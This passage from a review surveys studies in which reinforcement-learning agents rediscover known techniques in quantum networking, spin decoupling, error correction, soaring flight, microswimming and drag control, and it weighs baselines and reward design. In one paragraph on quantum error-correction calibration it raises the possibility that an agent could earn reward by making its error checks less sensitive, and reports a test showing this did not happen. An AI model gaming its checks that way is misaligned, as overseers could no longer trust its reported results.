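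Longer chains have too many possible sequences for this to work directly, so Wallnöfer and colleagues let the agent hand a short stretch of the chain to a sub-agent and use the sub-agent's solution as a single action. The standard scheme, which suits identical links, purifies every pair to the same working fidelity, swaps at every second station, and repeats. On chains with identical links, the agents' protocols used about as many pairs as this scheme, or slightly more on the longest. On a chain of eight unequal links, with fidelities from 0.6 to 0.8, the agents needed fewer pairs than the standard scheme, and their advantage was even larger on a chain with two very poor links among good ones.

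The result is useful, but the baseline was weak. It purified all eight links by the same rule, which an engineer who knew that two were poor would probably not do, and the study has no comparison with a scheme that people had designed for unequal links. The agents' protocols were also used to compare sites for a repeater station. For two parties 20 km apart with room for one station, the best of seven possible sites, near the middle, needed about 96,000 pairs and the worst needed 590 million.

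Wallnöfer and colleagues write that they "make use of existing knowledge in the specific design of the challenges" and that rediscovery under such guidance is very different from the original achievement, which included working out the relevant concepts and resources. Later work has continued both of their aims, rediscovering known methods and improving on them. *Quantum Agents for Algorithmic Discovery* (Kerenidis and Cherrat, 2025) reports agents that, without access to the known solutions, rediscovered an efficient circuit for the quantum Fourier transform, Grover's search algorithm, and the best strategies for several games in which entanglement helps the players. In *Reinforcement Learning for Quantum Network Control with Application-Driven Objectives* (2025), agents decide how to purify the entangled pairs that two parties use to make secret encryption keys. They matched or beat the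 baseline policies, producing up to 23% more key per unit of time.

### Pulses that protect a spin

Repeater stations must store qubits while they wait for messages from one another. When the simulated memories lost their contents in 1/31 of a second, Wallnöfer and colleagues' agents found no working protocol for the eight unequal links. Physicists have spent decades finding ways to make quantum states last longer, so agents have another set of known techniques to find.

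The simplest standard protocol is the spin echo, which Erwin Hahn reported in 1950. An atomic nucleus can act as a tiny magnet, or spin, which turns in a magnetic field at a speed that depends on the field's strength. The field varies slightly across a sample, so the spins drift out of step and their combined signal fades. If a radio pulse flips every spin by 180° after a time t, the fast spins, which were ahead, are now behind by the same angle, and all the spins come back into step at time 2t. Dynamical decoupling extends this idea to long sequences of pulses that cancel unwanted effects.

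An echo does nothing about the forces between neighbouring spins, because a 180° flip leaves that interaction unchanged. A 90° turn does change it. Write D_z for the interaction along the field, and D_x and D_y for what the spins effectively experience after turns to the other two axes. Then

D_x + D_y + D_z = 0

so the interaction averages out if the spins spend equal time in each of the three conditions. The WAHUHA sequence of 1968 achieves this with four pulses in six time slots. Cory48, from 1990, uses 48 pulses in 72 slots and cancels the interaction much more thoroughly.

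Peng, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Deep reinforcement learning for quantum Hamiltonian engineering*, looked for better sequences by evolving neural networks, much as Beeler and colleagues had done for heat engines. In each slot the network turns all the spins by 90° about x, −x, y or −y, or does nothing. It observes only the choices it has made so far, so the result is an open-loop sequence that a laboratory can play back. The simulator works out the fidelity F of the whole sequence (1 if the spins end up as though nothing had happened) and awards

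R = −ln(1 − F)

The logarithm keeps selection going among sequences that are already good, because an improvement from 0.99 to 0.999 is rewarded as much as one from 0.999 to 0.9999. Each population had between 201 and 3,001 networks, and the best one always survived unchanged. The simulation had only three spins and ran on a laptop.

Specialists usually make a sequence symmetric. They find pulses that cancel the largest unwanted term, then append the same pulses in reverse order with opposite signs, which removes half of the remaining terms. Many of the evolved sequences were not symmetric. Most of them followed a "yxx" pattern, with blocks of one pulse about y and two about x, each with either sign. Each block takes the spins through all three conditions in three slots, half as many as WAHUHA needs. The signs don't affect the interaction, so they can be chosen to cancel other errors. The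 networks also never left a slot empty, although both WAHUHA and Cory48 include empty slots.

Peng and colleagues had not seen the pattern before, but they note that a 1979 analysis had already found the advantage of cancelling the interaction every three slots and had questioned whether symmetry is always best. The break with symmetry is also less complete than it looks. One of the evolved sequences, with 12 pulses, becomes symmetric if its first two pulses move to the end and errors in the pulse angle are ignored. The score is the same wherever a repeating sequence starts, so training did not favour the version that a specialist would recognise.

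The networks needed human help to reach the best sequences. They could find good sequences when there was one imperfection, such as pulses that turn the spins slightly too far or have slightly the wrong frequency, but not when there were several. Peng and colleagues therefore studied the successful sequences, noticed the yxx pattern and worked out why it helps. They then restricted the search to yxx blocks, leaving only the signs to choose. For 48 pulses, this cuts the number of possibilities from about 4 × 10³³ to 3 × 10¹⁴. The evolved networks found yxx48 within this smaller space, and the researchers built yxx24 by hand from the 12-pulse sequence.

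The researchers tested both yxx24 and yxx48 on real crystals, where a sequence that relied on a flaw in the three-spin simulation would probably have failed. In calcium fluoride, both kept the spins' signal alive significantly longer than Cory48. In fluorapatite, a more disordered crystal, yxx48 did better than Cory48 throughout, while yxx24 led at first and then faded because of a stray field of unknown origin. In adamantane, on a different machine, yxx24 performed almost identically to Cory48, and yxx48 started out worse before catching up. Cory48 is also still better in simulation when the pulses are perfect and close together. The new sequences are therefore better for certain imperfections and equipment, which is what the networks had trained for.

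*SpinTune* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to assemble decoupling sequences from ready-made segments. *AI Scientist Discovered Robust Quantum Control* (2026) reports sequences that language-model agents produced for defects in diamond.

### Finding an error-correcting code

Decoupling cancels disturbances that stay the same for the length of the sequence. Random errors require quantum error correction, which spreads one qubit's state over several qubits. The simplest version, the three-qubit repetition code, turns a state (a, b) into a combination of 000, with weight a, and 111, with weight b. Parity checks then test whether two of the qubits agree, without revealing the value of either. If the first differs from the second while the second and third agree, the first has probably flipped, and an X gate flips it back.

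Fösel, Tighineanu and colleagues trained agents to protect a qubit without giving them an error-correcting code (*Reinforcement Learning with Neural Networks for Quantum Feedback*, 2018). A straightforward approach failed because the chance of finding a good sequence of actions at random was far below one in a trillion. The problem is much harder than teleportation, where a quarter of the cases need only four actions.

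Fösel and colleagues helped the agent in two ways. First, they rewarded it for the amount of quantum information that was still recoverable. This reward measures how well the best possible measurement could still distinguish two opposite starting states, using the pair that has become hardest to tell apart. It gives the agent credit for intermediate progress without specifying an error-correcting code, though formulating it takes a good deal of theory. Second, they trained a pair of networks. A teacher network learned with the complete simulated quantum state as its input, which no laboratory could provide, and a student network then learned to reproduce the teacher's behaviour from measurement results alone.

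The agents rediscovered the repetition code and repeated parity checks, and they chose each new check according to earlier results. They did so with substantial guidance from recoverable information, which describes the goal in a form that an agent can make gradual progress on, whereas the mountain car's bonus for pushing in the direction of travel described the right action.

### Learning on real quantum hardware

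An agent can also train directly on a quantum device. In *Realizing a deep reinforcement learning agent discovering real-time feedback control strategies*, Reuer, Landgraf and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to put a superconducting qubit in state 0, where it had to start each calculation. In each cycle, the agent receives the noisy microwave signal from a measurement and decides whether to flip the qubit, measure again or stop. The reward depends on a final check of the qubit, minus a small penalty for every cycle. Because the qubit loses its state within microseconds, the researchers ran the network on a special chip, where it adds only 48 nanoseconds to the response time.

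Training took less than three minutes and about 30,000 trials, and the error fell from around 50% to 0.2%. The known near-optimal method for a clear signal is to flip the qubit if the signal is above one threshold and stop if it is below another. The agent's policy closely resembled this rule and performed equally well. Reuer and colleagues then weakened the measurement until the signals for 0 and 1 overlapped by 25%. The agent learned to combine the current signal with the previous one, and it reached the same error as the threshold rule in fewer cycles. The threshold rule uses only the current signal, so this result is better evidence that memory helps than that the agent would beat a method an expert designed for a weak signal.

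More recent work has used learning at a larger scale, mostly to tune known techniques. Google Quantum AI and Google DeepMind (2025), in *Reinforcement learning control of quantum error correction*, trained an agent on the Willow processor, which ran the surface code, a grid of qubits with parity checks for both flips and sign errors. People supplied the code and its circuits, and the agent adjusted more than a thousand settings of the control pulses, such as strength and frequency. It was rewarded when the parity checks raised fewer alarms. The researchers also used the circuit's layout to tell the algorithm which settings could affect which alarms, so it did not have to learn this itself.

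After experts had tuned the processor as well as they could, the agent reduced the remaining error rate by about 20%. It could also follow settings that drifted during operation. The agent was rewarded when the checks raised fewer alarms, so in principle it could have earned its reward by making them less sensitive. To test this, the researchers measured errors in the protected information itself, which the reward did not include. Under artificial drift, these errors were 24% lower than with fixed settings, so the agent had suppressed real errors.

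Reinforcement learning may not be needed to calibrate a quantum processor. *Syndrome-based Calibration Using Gate-Error Amplification* (Kamen, Sanford and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler optimiser by Gong and colleagues, which makes small random changes to many settings at once and compares the results. In Gong and colleagues' simulations, it matched or outperformed a reinforcement learning baseline. Kamen and colleagues improved it with an established laboratory technique, repeating a gate so that small errors in its settings add up and become easier to detect. Two of the processor's two-qubit gates in a row cancel out, so three can replace one. In simulation, this cut the number of measurements by a factor of about eight. An agent that can only adjust pulse settings could not have found this technique, because it cannot repeat gates.

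Comparisons across tasks are also mixed. *The Quantum Control Hierarchy* (Rahman, Abd-Rabbou and Qiao, 2025) found in simulations that a hand-designed combination of error correction and decoupling preserved entanglement better than reinforcement learning did, but that learned control was better at creating entanglement quickly and at moving a quantum state through a disordered system. *Quantum control of solid state qubits via Reinforcement Learning* (Herb, Rossini and colleagues, 2026) simulated nuclear spins in diamond, which an agent controls indirectly through a nearby electron. The agent measures only the electron, and only at the end of each pulse sequence, which is more realistic than the access to the full quantum state that many earlier studies assumed. Agents trained with the surrounding spins in the simulation found more accurate pulses than agents trained without them, so they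 had adapted to the particular noise around the qubit.

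## Do agents learn to soar as birds and glider pilots do?

Agents have learned the two main techniques that birds and glider pilots use to soar. A glider has no engine, and an albatross on a long flight hardly flaps its wings. Both lose energy to drag, so they can stay up only by taking energy from moving air. In thermal soaring, which agents have learned even in real air, birds and pilots circle in a column of warm, rising air. In dynamic soaring, they cross back and forth between slow and fast layers of wind.

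### How moving air keeps a glider up

Take a model glider that flies at 8 m/s and sinks at 0.9 m/s in still air. If the air around it rises at 2 m/s, the glider climbs at 1.1 m/s. To stay inside the thermal it has to circle, and circling has a cost. A banked wing pulls partly sideways, so the glider must fly faster to support its weight, and it sinks faster too. For a wing held at a fixed angle to the airflow, a bank angle μ gives approximately

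radius of circle = v₀²/(g·sin μ)

sinking speed = s₀/(cos μ)^1.5

where v₀ and s₀ are the speed and the sinking speed in straight flight. At 15° of bank, the model glider flies a circle with a radius of 25 m and sinks at 0.95 m/s. At 30°, the radius is 13 m and the sinking speed is 1.12 m/s. A tight circle keeps the glider near the core of the thermal, where the air rises fastest, but the glider has to find the core first, and air is invisible.

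Dynamic soaring works without rising air. Suppose a bird flies upwind at 15 m/s through calm air just above the sea, then climbs into a layer where the wind blows at 10 m/s. Its speed over the water barely changes, but its airspeed, the speed of the air over its wings, rises to 25 m/s. The bird then turns around at the same airspeed. With the wind now behind it, it moves over the water at 35 m/s. When it dives back into the calm air, its airspeed also becomes 35 m/s. Ignoring drag, each loop increases the bird's airspeed by twice the difference in wind speed between the layers.

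Lord Rayleigh gave this explanation in 1883. For wind that strengthens gradually with height, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal dynamic soaring trades off energy harvest and directional flight*, write the rate at which a bird gains energy as

½·m·U²·σ·sin(2θ)·sin(ψ) − D·U

where m is the bird's mass, U its airspeed, D the drag and σ the increase in wind speed per metre of height. The climb angle θ is negative in a dive, and the heading ψ is 90° straight upwind and −90° straight downwind. The first term is positive when the bird climbs upwind and when it dives downwind. In a uniform wind σ is zero, and the bird can gain no more than it could in still air. Taylor, Reynolds and Thomas (2016), in *Soaring energetics and glide performance in a moving atmosphere*, distinguish this from gust soaring, which uses changes in the wind over time. They once saw jackdaws gain several metres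 when a gust blew them backwards.

Kempton, Wynn and colleagues (2022), in *Optimization of dynamic soaring in a flap-gliding seabird*, say that dynamic soaring is the only plausible explanation of how albatrosses glide such distances without flapping. Sachs, Traugott and colleagues (2012) tracked real albatrosses for *Flying at No Mechanical Energy Cost* and found that the birds gained energy in the upper turn, faster than flapping could supply it. This fits the example above, where the speed over the water rises only in the upper turn, while the airspeed rises at the two crossings.

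### Finding the core of a thermal

Helmut Reichmann, a champion glider pilot, advised finding a thermal's core by banking less steeply when the climb improves and more steeply when it weakens, which shifts the circle towards the stronger lift. An earlier learning program had recovered these rules in a smooth, stationary thermal, but other researchers had found that the rules fail once the air fluctuates even modestly. Reddy, Celani and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to soar in turbulent environments*, therefore trained a simulated glider in turbulent air, in a box 1 km on each side with a hot floor and a cold ceiling. Once a second, the agent could keep its bank angle or change it by 5°, up to a limit of 15° either way.

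Reddy and colleagues tested combinations of four observations: the vertical speed of the air, the rate at which that speed changes along the flight path, its difference between the wingtips, and the temperature. For each, the agent received only a reading of high, low or in between. The best pair was the change along the path and the difference between the wingtips, which together indicate whether the air rises faster ahead or to one side. Vertical speed measures the strength of the lift but doesn't show which way the core is, and temperature hardly helped.

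A reward at the end of each trial did not work, because the credit failed to reach the early decisions. After trying many alternatives, Reddy and colleagues rewarded every step with

R = w + C·a

where w is the vertical speed of the air at the next step, a is its rate of change and C is a constant. They added a large penalty for hitting the ground. After about 250 trials of two and a half minutes, or some ten hours of simulated flight, the glider's random wandering had turned into the spirals that birds and pilots fly. Agents that planned about 100 seconds ahead climbed best, and agents that considered only the next reward did significantly worse. In stronger turbulence, the agents learned to turn less steeply and to ignore small fluctuations.

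The agent earned reward at every step for being in rising air and for heading towards air that rises faster, but not for circling, so it had to work out how to turn in response to two coarse cues. A more neutral reward can also work. In *Empirical evaluation of a Q-Learning Algorithm for Model-free Autonomous Soaring*, Lecarpentier, Rapp and colleagues (2017) rewarded a simulated glider only for the rate at which its total energy increased. The agent had no model of a thermal and learned during the flight, taking 30 to 40 seconds to adjust when a thermal appeared or died away.

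### Fifteen days with a real glider

In *Glider soaring via reinforcement learning in the field*, Reddy, Wong-Ng and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment outdoors with a real glider, so the agent had no simulator to exploit. The glider had a two-metre wingspan and an autopilot that held the chosen bank angle. The agent distinguished 45 situations, based on the two cues from the simulations, again with three values each, and five bank angles from −30° to 30°. In each situation it could raise, lower or keep the bank angle.

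Measuring the cues took considerable engineering. A glider pitches and rolls when it turns, which can register on its instruments as a change in the wind, so the researchers modelled these motions and subtracted their effects. They also assumed that the best policy is the same for left and right turns, which reduced the table's 45 entries to 24 independent ones.

The researchers collected data over 15 days. On 12 of them the glider chose its actions at random, and on the other three it favoured actions that had looked good in the earlier data. They then pooled all the flights and calculated the best action for each situation.

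Rewarding the vertical speed of the air failed here, possibly because that speed stays similar for minutes at a time, whatever the glider does. Learning succeeded when the reward was the change in vertical speed by the next step. Reddy and colleagues proved that this substitution doesn't alter which policy is best. For a discount factor γ and a vertical air speed wₜ at step t,

Σ γᵗ(wₜ₊₁ − wₜ) = (1 − γ)·Σ γᵗwₜ₊₁ − w₀

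No action can change the initial vertical speed, w₀, so all policies rank the same under both rewards. The new reward sped up learning without favouring any particular manoeuvre.

The learned policy resembles Reichmann's rules when lift is equal on both wings, and also banks the glider towards the side with more lift when it is unequal. In three-minute trials over five days, the median climb rate was 0.35 m/s higher with the learned policy (49 trials) than with random actions (37 trials). The comparison excluded trials with little or no convection. On one flight, the glider stayed up for about 12 minutes and spiralled to the height of low clouds.

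Random actions are a weak baseline. *Opportunistic soaring by birds suggests new opportunities for atmospheric energy harvesting by flying robots* (Mohamed, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) describes hand-written programs that already centre small aircraft in thermals, but the field trials did not include one. The result is good evidence that the agent learned to use real thermals, but it doesn't show whether a pilot or a conventional autopilot would have climbed faster.

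### Comparing an agent with vultures

Wind carries thermals along, so a bird has to follow its thermal while circling. Flato, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *Revealing principles of autonomous thermal soaring in windy conditions*, trained a neural network to do this in simulation, raising the maximum wind speed from 2 to 4 to 6 m/s during training. The agent observed its speed, climb rate, bank angle, angle of attack (the angle of its wings to the airflow), direction relative to the wind, and the wind speed. It also received these six values for each of the previous eight seconds. It controlled its bank angle and angle of attack.

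At first, Flato and colleagues rewarded only the climb rate, and the agent crashed early in flight. With a penalty for losing stability, it flew steadily but did not stay near the thermal. It learned to soar only after they added a second penalty, equal to the agent's distance in metres from the centre of the thermal, divided by 50. At the agent's usual distance of about 25 m, this penalty is 0.5, slightly more than the agent's best average climb rate of 0.42 m/s, so the penalty made up a large part of the reward.

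Flato and colleagues write that their system "rediscovered" principles that glider pilots know: fly stably first, then stay near the thermal's centre. But the penalties in the reward directly encouraged both behaviours. The agent's handling of the wind is a better candidate for rediscovery, because no term in the reward described it. The agent tightened its turn whenever it was flying downwind, which shifted each circle along with the drifting thermal, as vultures and skilled pilots do. In winds of 1 to 3 m/s, it captured about 80% of the possible gain, where 0% is the best straight glide without a thermal and 100% is an ideal circle inside one.

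Flato and colleagues then compared an agent that had a vulture's weight and wing area with 243 flight paths of wild vultures, 9.4 hours in all. The agent and the vultures both circled at an average radius of about 30 m, with similar speeds, climb rates and bank angles. Some of this agreement was by design, because the researchers had chosen the strength and size of the simulated thermal to fit the vultures' average climb rate and radius. The comparison of flight directions is more independent of this fitting. Both the agent and the birds spent the most time flying downwind, although the pattern was stronger in the birds.

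Simplified flight models also help the agent. In *Co-Design of Aeroelastic Systems with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Li and Fasel (2026) point out that earlier simulations let the policy set angles such as the bank angle directly, which leaves out the pitching and rolling oscillations of a real aircraft. They trained an agent to soar with flexible wings while a second program optimised the wing design. They too had to shape the reward to get stable learning.

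### Learning to soar like an albatross

Most earlier studies of dynamic soaring, including those with reinforcement learning, looked for an efficient path over a whole cycle. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning step-level dynamic soaring in shear flow*, asked whether an agent could do without such a plan and react only to what it currently observed. They simulated a glider with the dimensions of an albatross, and a wind that rises with height z as

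w(z) = w_ref/(1 + exp(−(z − z₀)/δ))

This describes nearly calm air close to the water, a strong wind of speed w_ref above it, and a transition layer centred at height z₀, with a thickness that depends on δ. In training, w_ref varied from 6 to 20 m/s and δ from 0.55 to 1.17 m, so most of the change in wind happened within a few metres.

The agent had to reach a target about 510 m away, which was farther than it could glide. The target could be in any direction relative to the wind. The agent observed eight numbers: the target's position ahead and to the side, its own altitude, its horizontal and vertical airspeed, the wind along and across its heading, and the wind gradient. Every 59 milliseconds, a delay close to a bird's reaction time, it set its bank angle and its lift coefficient, which determines how much lift the wings produce at a given airspeed. It learned with soft actor-critic,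 the algorithm that Erdman and Noé used for quantum engines.

The agent reached the target in 97.3% of test flights. It first gained energy in the wind layer, then left the layer and glided almost straight to the target. The first phase was a repeating cycle with four stages:

1. In the slow air near the water, the agent turned upwind.
2. It climbed almost straight through the wind layer.
3. In the fast air above, it turned downwind.
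4. It descended almost straight back into the slow air.

This is the known albatross cycle, which the same laboratory's 2025 study of optimal paths divides into a headwind climb, an upper turn, a tailwind dive and a lower turn. The agent stored the energy mostly as speed, whereas a bird in a thermal stores it as height.

The policy is clearly closed-loop, since a memorised path would have failed in much less variable wind than the agent could handle. The agent trained in winds that were the same everywhere at a given height, but it still succeeded more than 95% of the time when the wind also varied from place to place. Its performance fell only when the wind changed over distances shorter than about 87 m, roughly the distance it needs to turn round.

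Chen and colleagues also compared the agent with tracked albatrosses. The agent's ground speed varied with direction much as the birds' did, and matched theirs more closely than the mathematically optimal paths did. They also compared how much the agent and the birds favoured energy gain over progress, but this is weaker evidence. The comparison follows the method of the 2025 study, whose bird tracks had no altitudes. In that study, Chen, Yin and colleagues estimated the birds' climb angles from their own simulations, so the birds' energy figures depended partly on a model of dynamic soaring.

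### What the dynamic-soaring agent was told

The full reward for each step of the flight had two parts. One paid for speed towards the target, and the other paid for energy gained from the wind, calculated with the first term of the energy formula above. The second part looks like a strong hint, since it is largest when the agent climbs upwind or dives downwind. Chen and colleagues tested its importance by training agents with different rewards and observations:

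| Set-up | Success in training | Success in tests |
|---|---|---|
| Full reward and observations | 95.5% | 97.3% |
| Reward for progress only | 92.6% | 94.5% |
| Reward for energy gain only | 58.0% | 62.4% |
| Reward for changes in total energy and distance | 93.4% | 91.8% |
| No wind gradient observed | 93.8% | 92.3% |
| Ground speed observed instead of airspeed | 93.1% | 97.9% |
| Wind observed as a strength and an angle | 53.7% | 62.4% |
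| Positions and wind observed along fixed compass axes | 74.8% | 88.0% |
| No wind observed | 30.8% | 23.0% |
| No airspeed observed | 0.0% | not tested |

Chen and colleagues report the same test result, 62.4% ± 4.9%, for both set-ups in the table and for an agent with a smaller network, so at least some of these figures may be copying errors. The training results support the same conclusions.

The energy term in the reward was almost unnecessary. Without it, the agent still reached the target in 94.5% of tests. It had to gain energy either way, because the target was beyond gliding range and hitting the water carried a 20-point penalty. Chen and colleagues saw the agents learn to avoid crashes first and only then to make faster progress. The agent's success without the energy term makes this a stronger case of rediscovery than if it had needed that term, although the detailed description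 of the four-stage cycle comes from the agent with both parts of the reward.

Rewarding the agent only for gaining energy worked much worse, because gaining energy and making progress require different flight paths. According to the formula, the agent gains energy fastest on a 45° climb straight into the wind or a 45° dive straight downwind, but it makes the fastest progress in level flight towards the target. The agent still received 20 points for arriving, but with a discount factor of 0.995, that reward is worth only about one point when arrival is 600 decisions away. The progress reward gives the agent useful feedback long before it arrives.

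The agent's observations mattered more than the energy hint. The agent could judge which side of the wind layer it was on from the wind's strength, but not from altitude alone, because the layer's height varied between trials. The learned policy relied heavily on wind strength, turning upwind and climbing in weak wind, then turning downwind and descending in strong wind. Without any wind readings, the agent succeeded in only 23% of tests, even though these left out the hardest directions and covered only those from 40° to 140° relative to the wind. Without airspeed, it had no measure of its own motion and learned nothing useful. Replacing airspeed with ground speed made training slower and less stable but did little harm to the final result, since the agent could work out its airspeed from its ground speed and the wind.

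The form of the observations also made a large difference. Success in training fell from 95.5% to 53.7% when the agent received the wind as a strength and an angle instead of as components along and across its heading, although both forms contain the same information. Agents that used compass axes failed completely when the wind direction was very different from the one in training. With axes that turned with the glider, a single policy worked for every wind direction.

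The training schedule and starting conditions also helped the agent. Training began with targets roughly across the wind and gradually added the harder upwind and downwind ones. When Chen and colleagues trained on all directions from the start, the success rate for targets directly upwind and downwind fell below 40%. Every flight began in the upper half of the wind layer or just above it, with enough airspeed to manoeuvre and a heading roughly across the wind, so the agent had to learn how to use the layer but not how to take off or find one.

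## Do agents find known ways to swim and to change drag, and why do they sometimes fail?

Agents have learned known ways to swim at the scale of bacteria, where water stops a swimmer almost as soon as it stops pushing, and known ways to change the drag on much larger bodies. They have also missed techniques that they were able to carry out, often because the right first move earned no reward, or lost some, until later moves made up for it.

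### Swimming without momentum

The Reynolds number compares the effect of a fluid's momentum with the effect of its viscosity:

Re = U·L/ν

where U is the swimmer's speed, L its length and ν the kinematic viscosity of the fluid. For a person in a pool it is around a million, and for a bacterium it is below one ten-thousandth. At such low values, the distance a swimmer covers depends only on the sequence of shapes it goes through, and the speed of each movement makes no difference. A scallop swims by opening slowly and snapping shut. In a very viscous fluid, the snap would exactly undo whatever the opening had achieved. The physicist Edward Purcell described this in 1977 in what became the scallop theorem: a stroke that looks the same when a film of it runs backwards produces no net movement. A body with a single hinge has no other kind of stroke.

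A body with two moving parts can get around the theorem. In 2004 Ali Najafi and Ramin Golestanian designed a swimmer made of three spheres in a line, joined by two rods that can shorten and lengthen. The swimmer shortens the left rod, then the right, then lengthens the left, then the right. A film of this stroke looks different in reverse, and the swimmer creeps forward.

In *Self-learning how to swim at low Reynolds number* (2018), Tsang, Tong and colleagues had an agent control a simulated body of this kind. The agent observes which rods are short and shortens or lengthens one rod per step. Its reward is the distance the body's centre moves in the desired direction. It learns by Q-learning, which keeps a table of the estimated return for each action in each situation. In the run the paper illustrates, the agent first moved back and forth on the spot, then settled on Najafi and Golestanian's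 stroke after about 60 steps.

The agent has to look ahead to find this stroke. With the rod lengths in the study (10 sphere radii when long, 6 when short), the simulator's formulas give these rewards:

| Step | Movement of the centre, in sphere radii |
|---|---|
| Shorten the left rod | −0.020 |
| Shorten the right rod | +0.106 |
| Lengthen the left rod | +0.106 |
| Lengthen the right rod | −0.020 |

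The cycle gains 0.172 radii but starts with a loss. If the agent shortens the right rod first, it gains 0.020 immediately. It must then either lose that 0.020 by lengthening the rod again or lose 0.106 by shortening the left one. An agent that maximizes only its next reward chooses the smaller loss, so it shortens and lengthens the right rod forever.

Tsang and colleagues measured how foresight, which is set by the discount factor, affected a swimmer with four spheres, running 1,000 simulations for each setting. With a discount factor of 0.2 or less, the agents never learned to swim. At 0.3 to 0.4, they learned a mediocre four-step stroke. At 0.5 or more, given enough training, they learned the best known stroke, which has six steps and sends a wave of contraction along the body. But agents with too much foresight, at 0.9, took longer to learn it.

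With three spheres, the agent had little to discover. It has two choices in each of four configurations, so there are only 16 possible policies. One moves the swimmer forward, one moves it backward, and the other 14 end up moving it back and forth. Longer bodies are a harder test, and agents with up to ten spheres all learned the travelling wave. Tsang and colleagues calculate that trying every stroke of the same length would take 2(N − 1)^(2N−1) steps for N spheres, or about 2.7 × 10¹⁸ for ten, and the agents needed far fewer. But few people would search that way, because a ten-sphere body has only 512 configurations with nine possible moves each, and a programmer could tabulate all 4,608 moves and compute the best cycle directly.

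An experiment that changed the swimmer's surroundings gives better evidence of discovery. Tsang and colleagues moved the three-sphere swimmer to a surface with sliding friction, where the spheres no longer push on one another through a fluid. Najafi and Golestanian's stroke produces no net movement there. The agent, which could now move both rods at once, soon learned a different stroke. Back in the viscous fluid, it returned to the original stroke, although the one for friction also works there. The agent had the same actions available in both media, so the physics of each medium determined which stroke it learned.

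### Surfing on currents

Plankton also must find their way through water that moves faster than they swim. Cai and colleagues describe an early simulation in which Q-learning agents learned to escape from vortices and ride rising water, and they call the agents' strategies near-optimal. That judgment depends on what the agents are compared with, and many studies have compared theirs only with a naive swimmer that always points upwards.

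Mecanna, Loisy and Eloy (2025), in *A critical assessment of reinforcement learning methods for microswimmer navigation*, used a stronger baseline. Their agent tries to get as high as possible while swimming at about half the speed of the surrounding flow. It chooses its direction and earns the height it gains at each step. It can't sense the current itself, because it drifts along with it, but it can sense how the current changes from point to point. A rule called surfing, which Loisy and Eloy had published with three colleagues in 2022, uses the same information. The surfer swims in the direction of

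exp(τG)·ẑ

where ẑ points straight up, G is the matrix of local changes in the flow's velocity, and τ is roughly how long those changes persist along the swimmer's path. When τ is small, the direction is approximately

ẑ + τ·(direction and rate of increase of the upward flow)

so the surfer heads upwards but leans towards water that rises faster. The rule comes from optimal control theory, which gives the best direction for a swimmer that knows every change in the flow it is going to meet. The surfer assumes that the changes it senses now will last for a time τ and that nothing matters after that. With τ = 0, it becomes the naive swimmer.

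Mecanna and colleagues trained agents with Q-learning, with PPO and with A2C, a simpler relative of PPO. They ran each algorithm ten times in each flow, for a million trials per run, and evaluated the best agent. The scores show the height gained relative to the naive swimmer:

| Flow | Surfing rule | PPO | A2C | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady grid of vortices | 1.48 | 1.62 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
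| Steady three-dimensional flow | 2.08 | 2.35 | 2.32 | 1.90 |
| Two-dimensional turbulence | 1.51 | 1.51 | 1.20 | 1.17 |

In the steady flows, PPO did better than the surfing rule by learning features of the particular flow. For example, the three-dimensional flow contains a tube of fast-rising water, which the agent learned to enter quickly. Turbulence has no permanent features to learn, and Mecanna and colleagues tested the agents on a part of the simulation held out of training. In turbulence, PPO learned a noisy version of surfing, in which τ varies with the observation. It scored the same as the rule, so this is a convincing rediscovery, though the designers had chosen an observation that contains all the information surfing needs.

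The other two algorithms improved on the naive swimmer but fell far short of surfing in turbulence. Q-learning sorted each observation into only three levels and could swim only along the main axes. When Mecanna and colleagues restricted the surfing rule to those directions, it still scored 1.39, so the restriction explains only part of the gap. A2C used the same neural networks as PPO, so its lower score is probably due to its training method and settings. Mecanna and colleagues tuned the settings of all three algorithms by hand and found that performance was highly sensitive to some of them. A researcher who had tried only Q-learning might have concluded that surfing is too hard for an agent to find.

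### Raising and lowering drag in real water

Water flowing past a cylinder forms vortices that peel off alternately from its two sides. They leave a wake of low pressure behind the cylinder, and the difference in pressure between front and back produces most of the drag. Experiments in the 1980s showed that rotating the cylinder alters these vortices. A simple recipe is to swing it to and fro:

ω(t) = A·sin(2πft)

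where ω is the rotation rate, A its maximum and f the frequency of the swing.

Terpin and D'Andrea (2025), in *Using reinforcement learning to probe the role of feedback in skill acquisition*, trained agents to control a real cylinder in a small water channel they built inside a 90-litre aquarium. They first measured how much the recipe could change drag there, testing 129 settings three times each. At the highest rotation rate they allowed, a swing at 0.8 Hz raised drag by 26.6% and one at 3.0 Hz cut it by 29.7%. A cylinder of this size in open water would shed vortices at roughly 0.6 Hz, so the swing that raised drag was close to the wake's natural frequency, while the one that cut drag was much faster.

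The agent set the rotation rate 30 times a second. The reward was the change in drag since the start of the episode, with increases counted as positive in one task and decreases in the other. In every run, the agent observed the drag, its own last command and the actual speed of the motor. In half of the runs, it also received a map of the flow behind the cylinder, calculated in real time from camera images of tiny glass spheres in the water. The learning algorithm, DreamerV3, builds a model that predicts the results of actions and trains the agent on those predictions. Terpin and D'Andrea used its default settings.

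Each run had a budget of 60 minutes, in 60 one-minute episodes with a minute's rest between them to let the water settle. Terpin and D'Andrea did ten runs for each combination of task and observations. They counted a run as successful once an episode reached 80% of the recipe's effect, and they averaged the last ten episodes to get the final result:

| Task | Flow map | Average time to success | Final change in drag |
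|---|---|---|---|
| Raise drag | yes | 10.1 minutes | +25.5% |
| Raise drag | no | no run succeeded | +1.8% |
| Lower drag | yes | 4.4 minutes | −32.4% |
| Lower drag | no | 9.0 minutes | −31.4% |

With the flow map, the agents nearly matched the recipe for raising drag and did slightly better than the one for lowering it. Without the map, they still learned to lower drag, using a rotation sequence that Terpin and D'Andrea describe as approximately sinusoidal, like the known recipe. The agents didn't have to discover that rotation matters, because it was the only action they could take. But the reward specified only the goal, and they could choose any rotation rate up to the limit at each step, so they discovered the rhythm themselves. They also learned in real water, so they could not have exploited a flaw in a simulator.

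### When the early reward points the wrong way

Agents failed to raise drag without the map, even though the two known recipes differ only in frequency and the two rewards differ only in sign. Terpin and D'Andrea attribute this failure to the fact that drag usually falls at first, even when it later rises. In 94.4% of the 4,918 episodes they analysed, drag dropped by more than about 1% within the first five seconds. In 1,092 episodes, drag later rose substantially and stayed high until the end, and 96.1% of these began with a drop.

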